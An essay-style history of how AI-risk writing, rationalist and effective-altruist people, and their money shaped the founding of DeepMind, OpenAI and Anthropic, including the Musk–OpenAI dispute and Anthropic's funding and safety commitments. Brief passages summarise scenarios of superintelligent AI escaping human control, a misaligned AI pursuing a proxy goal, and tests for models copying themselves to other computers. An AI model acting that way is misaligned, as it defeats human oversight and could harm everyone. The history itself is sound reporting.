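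The shortage of money did not last. After their neural network succeeded at image recognition in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto auctioned themselves. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, Metz and colleagues report. If three people with no product could fetch that price, a team led by Hassabis and Legg could very likely have found a rich backer by 2013. The community therefore gave the founders a head start of perhaps two or three years. That head start mattered because DeepMind used it to hire researchers and build the system that made Google want to buy the company.

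### Later investors and Thiel's withdrawal

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has written that his investment fund did not take part in DeepMind's first round, although people often say that he and Thiel paid for the company's start. The fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, which would have been worth some $6.5 million at the price Google eventually paid. Tallinn's investment therefore cannot have brought DeepMind into existence.

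Musk's investment mattered more. He met Hassabis about two years after the first round, at a Founders Fund conference. Thiel's fund had backed both men, which made them more likely to meet. Musk later gave Hassabis a tour of SpaceX, and over lunch he explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine could follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

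By then support for DeepMind at Founders Fund was weakening, though accounts differ on why. According to Mallaby's history, as interpreted in the LessWrong article *Book review*, Thiel gave up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre, since hardly anyone outside the field was talking about AGI in 2012. It is easier to understand coming from an investor who looks for ideas that others reject. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook were trying to buy the company, and the Hinton auction had just shown how many rich firms wanted AI researchers.

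In the podcast interview, Mallaby stresses a simpler problem, which was that each round required a bigger cheque and the other partners wanted to know what DeepMind would sell. Hassabis thought the question missed the point, because AGI would transform every product. Nosek came back enthusiastic from board meetings in London, but his partners had not attended and did not share his enthusiasm. Nosek kept assuring Hassabis that the fund would lead the next round.

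The Breakdown reports that Hassabis was counting on $65 million in the third round and that Thiel's Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million when the deal was nearly complete. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind came close to missing its payroll. Mallaby told Ferriss that the fund pulled out of leading the round but still put some money in. Either way, the circle that had made DeepMind possible did not provide all the money it needed to grow, which limits how much of DeepMind's later work one can credit to the movement's money.

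### The sale to Google and its conditions

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, which he believed was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues say he changed his mind when large companies began competing for AI researchers. Nearly missing payroll gave him another reason. He was also tired of pitching to investors, and told Mallaby that he felt his brain was atrophying.

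Meanwhile, Google executive Alan Eustace had written to Hassabis unexpectedly. Google's co-founder Larry Page had given Eustace the name that morning. According to *Book review*, Musk may have helped to prompt this by boasting to Page about his stake in DeepMind. Page was also interested because his father had done academic work on early AI, and a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games impressed him. Page told Hassabis that he could spend his career building something like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI now.

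Facebook and Musk also wanted the company. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house and, by Mallaby's account, tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing as well as AI. Zuckerberg was equally thrilled about all three, and Hassabis concluded that he did not understand how much more important AI was. Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk did not have enough computing power.

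DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI it produced. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. The founders' insistence is good evidence that their worry about AI was sincere, because it helped rule out the bigger payout. But Hassabis also preferred Google because he wanted its computers and had already decided that Zuckerberg was the wrong partner.

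The conditions also reflected an idea that Hassabis shared with Nick Bostrom and others. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but agreed with its members that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre until they had built a safe superintelligence. An oversight board made sense if there was going to be only one such project. Musk attended the board's first meeting, held in August 2015 in a conference room next to his office at SpaceX, and within months he had helped to found a competitor.

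### Atari, AlphaGo and the people they drew in

The Atari system was DeepMind's first widely noticed result, and it combined two methods. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a reward when it does well. Deep learning trains a neural network with many layers to find patterns in raw data. DeepMind gave its program only the pixels on the screen and the score, with no rules, and had it learn games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The network estimated a value Q(s, a) for each action a that the player could take in a situation s, meaning the total reward it could expect if it took that action and then played well. After each move it adjusted the estimate towards

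r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it had just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum covers all the actions a′ available there. The number γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count a little less. By repeating this over a very large number of moves, the network could learn that an action was good even when the points came much later.

The method's success on different games mattered more than how well it played any one of them, because it gave Hassabis some evidence that one learning system could acquire many skills. The games were also excellent marketing, because the investors he was pitching to had grown up with Atari.

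Google then supplied more money than any earlier investor could have. The Breakdown cites staff costs of $260 million a year shortly after the purchase, more than a hundred times Founders Fund's initial investment. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following decade.

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was the best-known early product of this spending. Go's 19-by-19 board allows 129,960 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess, and a program cannot search through everything that might follow. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it concentrated its search on the sequences of moves that looked best. In South Korea in March 2016, it beat one of the world's strongest players in a match with a $1 million prize, which about 200 million people watched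 online. Most researchers had expected a win like this to take another ten years.

AlphaGo made AI famous, but it came too late to inspire OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and their colleagues had announced the previous December. They were responding to DeepMind's Atari work and, above all, to Google's ownership of DeepMind.

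## OpenAI: founded out of fear of a rival's AI

A person who becomes convinced that AI could end human history can campaign for regulation, fund safety research, try to restrain the leading lab from inside, or start their own lab. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could lead a reader to any of these responses, and a reader who thought nobody could stop others from building AI had a reason to start a lab. For Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the others were at Google, DeepMind's new owner. Between August 2014 and December 2015, the two men tried all four responses.

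### Warnings and a conference

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". His fear predated the book. It seems to have started over lunch with Demis Hassabis, who was trying to build advanced AI and alarmed Musk enough that he invested in DeepMind.

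In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had started the year before, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The guests included Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had been one of the two students in the Toronto auction of 2012. The organisers wanted people who feared AI and people who built it to agree on research that would make it safer, and thousands signed the open letter that followed. Within a fortnight Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The emails that have since come out don't suggest that anyone planned a new lab in Puerto Rico. But the conference made the danger of AI a respectable subject among working researchers, and it brought Musk and Sutskever together with the founders of DeepMind, whom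 they would be competing against by the end of the year.

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on the subject soon afterwards. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He compared a machine that wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal to a person who washes off bacteria without wishing them ill. The argument is Bostrom's, and Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

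In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government to create an agency to monitor companies' progress. Past a certain point, the agency might require developers to work only on computers with no outside connection and to have a human approve each step when software improves itself. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents. He also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine intelligence. This reasoning also gives anyone who considers himself one of the good guys a reason to want a lab.

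Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI; and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who would later lead Anthropic. This is some of the firmest evidence that Altman was talking to rationalists and effective altruists before OpenAI existed, though it does not show what they changed.

He had other sources too. He recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, and a university adviser whose excitement about brain research had stayed with him. In a footnote he said that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, citing software that beat people at video games by looking at the screen. DeepMind had become known for results like this, so its success helped make the threat seem real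 to him.

### The emails

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI and thought it could attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

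These messages are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, after he had become its competitor. They are better evidence of motive than anything Altman or Musk said later, because the two men wrote them before there was a lab to defend. But Altman was also trying to win over Musk, who had spent a year warning about AI, so he would naturally have picked reasons that Musk shared.

By 24 June Altman's plan was for the lab to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as a first-class requirement. It would start with seven to ten people. Where it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five governors would decide. He proposed Musk, himself, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy. Of the five, only Musk and Altman became chairmen of OpenAI. Altman and Musk had also discussed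 a letter calling for regulation, but Altman now thought it better to get the lab going first and release the letter afterwards. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

In August, Musk still hosted the first meeting of the board that was supposed to oversee DeepMind's AGI. He had already approved the plan by then, so if the meeting disappointed him, it could only have confirmed his decision.

The founders' emails that autumn are mostly about money and hiring. When Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent a draft announcement in November, the founders were thinking of $100 million. Musk said they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On 11 December, launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone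 on the team large counter-offers, and he suggested raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join, and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that organisations they knew well had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that they had right on their side.

### Page's insult, and what the founders wanted

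Musk has since given a much simpler account. At the trial of his lawsuit, which opened in Oakland in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and concluded it was "an open-source non-profit", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

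The dates don't fit this account well. The New York Times history by Metz and colleagues places the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two months after Altman had proposed the lab and some weeks after Musk had agreed to it. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it in 2013. Musk would then have spent about two years funding safety research and staying close to DeepMind before he backed a competitor. On either date, the insult alone does not explain OpenAI's founding. Musk's testimony about Google's position is a more convincing explanation. He told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also describes evidence that he and Altman agreed that year to build AI more responsibly than the companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg.

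Altman, by contrast, told the jury that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it, and pointed to Musk's early push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The emails from 2017 support his claim about control. OpenAI had by then concluded that it needed far more computing power, and it realised in early 2017 that this would cost billions, according to a timeline it published during the lawsuit. While the founders were discussing a for-profit company to raise the money, Musk asked for more than half of the shares and for initial control, although he said this would change quickly.

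On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman with doubts about each of them. They told Musk that he had shown them how important absolute control was to him. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. Yet the same letter gives the best reason to think that the founders' fear was sincere. Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that the purpose of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", that he worried Hassabis might create one, and that they worried about it too. Even in a private dispute over shares, with no public to impress, they treated this as a danger they all accepted.

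Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until its founders committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in February 2018, having decided that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told the court in 2026 that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI.

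On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury did not settle which man had told the truth about his motives. Musk complained that the court had never ruled on the merits and announced an appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

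The scientists had their own reasons for joining. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that the earliest and simplest idea about AI, neural networks, had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough hardware. He thought that within four years an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided someone had found the right algorithm. This belief would have made him want to work on AGI somewhere, but he could have done so at Google, which had offered him a great deal of money to stay. Another founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI first offered him $175,000. They must have accepted less money partly for the mission and partly for the freedom to publish and to build a lab from nothing.

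### Alexander's objection

The founders accepted Bostrom's warning but not his remedy. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy at the launch that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and that everyone would be able to use it, instead of, say, just Google. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman thought that if a bad person got hold of one, the many AIs in good hands would contain him, just as good people outnumber and restrain bad ones.

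Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers, replied six days after OpenAI's launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that Altman and Musk talked only about who would use a superhuman machine, when the harder problem was whether anyone could control it. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as necessary, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr Amoral has the advantage because he skips the testing. The best hope had been that the top researchers would all join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes everything, Dr Amoral can download the plans, add a supercomputer and switch the machine on while Dr Good is still testing.

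The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to superhuman too fast for anyone to adjust. Alexander defended this by noting that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from there to nuclear weapons. The second is that such a machine would be hard to control. He agreed that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, OpenAI's plan would make sense, because the main danger would then be one owner with too much power. AI has improved over years, with several companies close together, which is nearer to the slow case. His second assumption has held up better. He agreed with Musk that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and concluded that it should be no more open than they are.

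His essay reached the founders quickly. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email from someone who cited it and asked for a counter-argument. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

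Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately accepted much of the rationalist objection, but they stayed open because it helped them hire. Before the launch, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Alexander found it hard to believe that people who had read Bostrom were making such a simple mistake. He suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" because less careful teams were moving so fast. Yudkowsky later judged the launch much more harshly.

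### How much OpenAI owed to the warnings

In 2015, few AI researchers could have taught Musk and Altman to fear AI. Many prominent ones thought Bostrom's views were implausible or a distraction, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called such fears a "Frankenstein complex". Only a small circle of writers and their readers believed that AGI might come within decades and might kill everyone. Altman credited Bostrom at the time, and in 2023 he also credited Yudkowsky.

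Without that writing, Altman might still have wanted a competitor to Google. He ran an investment firm, he had liked AI since university, and after 2012 it was an obvious investment. But he would probably have backed an ordinary company. He began his proposal to Musk by asking whether anyone could stop AI, an unusual opening for a business pitch. Musk would have had little reason to fund a non-profit that he expected no return from, and could have hired the researchers he wanted at Tesla, as he did later. Belief in the danger was close to necessary for the creation of the lab that opened in December 2015.

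Rationalist ideas about AI were nowhere near sufficient to produce OpenAI. Yudkowsky's institute had held them for more than a decade and had built nothing of consequence. Musk made it possible to announce $1 billion instead of $100 million, telephoned hesitant recruits, and made the project credible by lending it his name. Without Altman, he would probably have gone on funding research and watching DeepMind, because the proposal and most of the organising came from Altman and Brockman. If Google had not owned DeepMind, Musk and Altman would have had no rival to oppose. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its success would be very bad news because of what he called its philosophy of one mind to rule the world.

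That phrase also shows how far his fear had moved from the rationalists'. They mainly feared an AI that nobody could control. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worried at least as much that Hassabis or Page would control it, a worry someone could have had from reading only business news. AI-risk writing raised the stakes of this ordinary fear of monopoly until acting on it seemed worth giving up a fortune.

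### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI was fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to it, paid in equal yearly installments over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

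Open Philanthropy justified the grant mostly by the board seat that came with it. It thought that a handful of industrial labs would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, and its advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fit that description. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Citing Alexander's essay among its sources, Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly but was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and Karnofsky's housemates, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

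The funder was worried about the danger described in Bostrom's book. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes the arguments about his scenario, in which a machine escapes control, as particularly detailed. Altman and Karnofsky had read the same case and drawn different conclusions, and the grant was partly an attempt to bring the two together.

Critics inside the community objected at once, among them the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat cheap because the $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI did not need the money, it was getting something else, most likely an endorsement from the people best known for worrying about AI. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's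 other AI-safety grants put together, so a newcomer deciding where to give would take it as the field's considered judgement. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that a close competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was before.

One commenter replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's endorsement. Another doubted that OpenAI actually had the $1 billion, since donors had only pledged it, and thought the $30 million grant might be a significant share of its cash. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because the grant would then be helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the risk.

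The second commenter was right about the pledge. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's later figures for its non-profit fundraising, which put Musk's donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it provided over a fifth of the total, far more than 3 per cent.

That still leaves open what OpenAI would have done without it. One defender of the grant, a former board member of the AI company Vicarious, went back over correspondence from 2016 and talked it through with Karnofsky. He concluded that there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would not have started up. The likeliest difference, he thought, was that it would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, and another possibility was that the first donors would have given more. A sceptic answered that research at the frontier is more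 like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs, say, $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that impresses investors. On those invented numbers a lab with $100 million has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises it to 73 per cent:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, and 1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

The grant gave OpenAI a modest gain, which would be smaller if other donors would have filled part of the gap. The sceptic is right that more money allows more attempts. But OpenAI already existed when it got the grant, and Microsoft later invested far more, so a few months more or less of donated money probably did not decide whether OpenAI survived.

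The effect of Karnofsky's board seat is harder to judge. According to the same defender, he kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The emails contain one example of him using his influence. In September 2017, during the quarrel over control, Altman reported that Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea of a for-profit company and might give considerably more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but said Karnofsky had not firmly committed. OpenAI stayed a non-profit for another year and a half, but chiefly because the founders could not agree with Musk. In March 2019 it announced a company whose investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, with Karnofsky on the board of the non-profit that controlled it.

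He has since agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He gave up the seat in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to start a competitor.

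## Anthropic: founders, staff and money from AI-safety networks

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with a group of colleagues. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) counted eleven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* counts seven founders, so the larger figure presumably includes people who joined in the first months.

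In March 2023, Anthropic argued that some dangers and some safety methods appear only in the largest models, so a lab that cared about safety had to train such models itself. It conceded that this might speed up the development of the technology it feared, but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Dario and others had also fallen out with Sam Altman. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that they complained to board members about him. They felt he had let them argue about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, when he had already made up his mind. Hao thinks the split was partly about power, since Dario wanted to steer AI by his own values. One person who left with him told her they were "on a clock", because each generation of models would cost far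 more to train than the last. The hurry makes sense only if the founders meant to compete from the start, since someone who only wanted to study safety could have gone to a university or a non-profit.

### The founders' ties

Dario Amodei was involved in effective altruism years before OpenAI existed. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the evidence. Daniela recalled that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, when it was new. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. By the time of the OpenAI grant, he was Holden Karnofsky's adviser and housemate.

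Amodei's relations with the rationalists were more argumentative. On 27 October 2013, while a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, he joined Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student, to discuss strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. MIRI (2014) introduced the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community and published a list of the disagreements. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), Karnofsky opens by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another how bad MIRI's strategy was.

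Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that maximises smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. They thought researchers could plausibly build a system that only answered questions, and that examining its internal state should not be too hard. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be really hard to build, and expected the insides of AI programs to be opaque at first. Amodei guessed that Google might build a vision system based on neural networks within 10 or 20 years, and doubted that an AI with parts like this would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would accept such a part if it only perceived things and made no decisions, but he wanted the overall design to be safe from the ground up and doubted that anyone could add safety afterwards.

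Anthropic's first research programme followed Amodei's position in this argument. Its 2021 plan was to start with large neural networks, build tools for looking inside them and train them with more human feedback. Amodei had found his subject and some of his opponents through the rationalists, but he rejected their method.

The other founders' ties are thinner or harder to document. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two others. Christiano had done mathematical research with MIRI before joining OpenAI. The paper restated worries about advanced AI as problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reported Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems, and that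 researchers can do it in the same way as any other machine learning.

Jared Kaplan, a physicist, was Amodei's friend from graduate school and a former roommate. Jack Clark was a technology journalist before becoming OpenAI's policy director. Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had worked with Amodei on language models. The Effective Altruism Forum post names only the two Amodeis among the founders as having ties to the movement. The others may also have had ties, but old friendships and shared work at OpenAI explain the group's membership at least as well as a common ideology does.

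### The money

Effective altruists and rationalists supplied much more of Anthropic's early funding than they had of DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn led its first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the most famous effective altruist in business, led the second.

| Date | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and others |
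| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| 2023–24 | $8 billion | Amazon |
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed (lead) and others |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ (lead) and others |

The first-round investors included Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the money did not come only from the movement. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the company, says Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

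About $500 million of the 2022 round came from FTX. *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a forum discussion from the time of FTX's collapse that November, estimated that the round's investors together held about 14 per cent of the company, based on a reported valuation of $4 billion. FTX's shares carried no votes, so the money gave Bankman-Fried little control. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. The estate would have received several times as much if it had waited two years.

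The safety networks funded Anthropic's start but hardly any of its growth. Its first two rounds raised $704 million, about a twentieth of the $13 billion it raised in a single round at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Google also invested about $300 million around the start of 2023 and billions more later. Dubach writes that the valuation had reached $380 billion by February 2026.

Tallinn denies that even the start depended on him. He has written that the founders could have set up the company just as easily without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation, and that venture capitalists would probably have funded it from the beginning. He believes the founders chose investors like him to limit the profit motive early on. He has an obvious interest in playing down his role, but he is probably right about the 2021 round. The team had just built GPT-3, an achievement investors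 could recognise without sharing the community's beliefs about AI. DeepMind's founders had no such achievement to show investors in 2010.

Bankman-Fried's $500 million would have been harder to replace. Cohere, another young language-model company, raised $125 million from venture investors in early 2022, and Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind co-founded, raised $225 million that spring. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, which made such companies an obvious investment at the end of the year. Without FTX, Anthropic would probably have raised a few hundred million dollars less in 2022, and might have trained smaller models for a year or sold a stake to a cloud company sooner.

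The people who knew the arguments about AI best made different decisions about investing in Anthropic. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn, who did invest, says he also hesitated over signalling approval, and he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He acknowledges that critics of this policy have a fair point, but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused.

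### Early staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Tallinn acknowledges that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. The company did hire from their circles. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early, was the 67th signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. Evan Hubinger came from MIRI and went on to run a team that tests Anthropic's alignment work for flaws. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined in 2024, and Karnofsky joined in January 2025. In a comment on the forum post, an employee who identifies as an effective altruist described Anthropic as far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than an effective altruist organisation.

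80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, recommended jobs at Anthropic and still did in 2025, though mostly safety-related roles. Such advice can lead people who worry about AI to work at a company that builds it. Safety researchers also help a lab indirectly, because a good safety team attracts other staff and reassures customers.

Muehlhauser, who led MIRI in 2013, later worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Of the five people present for the 2013 argument, one became Anthropic's chief executive, another joined its staff and Muehlhauser became a director.

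Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors from deciding everything. The trustees hold no shares but have the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. Christiano was an early trustee. In 2025 the trustees included Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long funded. Their ties are mostly to effective altruism's work on global poverty, and none of the three came from MIRI or LessWrong. Anthropic's lawyer told Time that Amazon and Google hold no voting shares, so they cannot outvote the trust.

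Critics doubt that the trust uses its power. It took a long time to fill its seats, and the directors it chose include Jay Kreps, a software founder, and Reed Hastings of Netflix. The company praised both for their experience building large businesses. The choice of trustees is good evidence of whom the founders trusted, but much weaker evidence that effective altruists control what Anthropic does.

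### The promise that supporters remember

Many early supporters believed that Anthropic would study the most capable models without speeding up the race. Moskovitz wrote that he understood the company's policy was not to advance the frontier, though he later took the comment down. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom many rationalists read, talked to Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best, waiting for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Nishad Singh, the FTX executive, reportedly had the same impression.

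Some employees remember it differently. One told a LessWrong author that the company never explicitly committed to this, but was generally trying to do it for a while. Another asked about strategy before joining and understood that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, but did not hear that it would never advance the state of the art.

Anthropic's own statements fall between these accounts. In March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish work on capabilities because it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. This was real restraint, since Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT, but it did not commit the company to doing the same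 with later models.

Anthropic made a different case to investors outside the movement. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch document in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It would have had no reason to make this argument if it planned to stay behind.

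In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the new model family "sets new industry benchmarks". Anthropic's defenders replied that Opus barely beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests and did worse than one newer version of GPT-4, so it had hardly moved the frontier. They had a point about that release, but Anthropic's later models clearly advanced the frontier, and by 2026 the company was regularly competing for first place.

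Supporters' belief in the promise is well documented, but the promise itself is not. Several people independently remember much the same thing, and Anthropic's conduct until 2024 fitted it, so Amodei probably described something close to Gwern's version as the plan. But these are recollections of private conversations, and nobody has produced a written commitment. An investor who had relied on the plan may not have cared much whether Anthropic had broken a promise or abandoned a strategy. Anthropic never clearly announced that the strategy had changed.

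### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying themselves to other computers. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger safeguards than the one below, and said Anthropic would stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own frameworks.

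In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model, though it had not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson said that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

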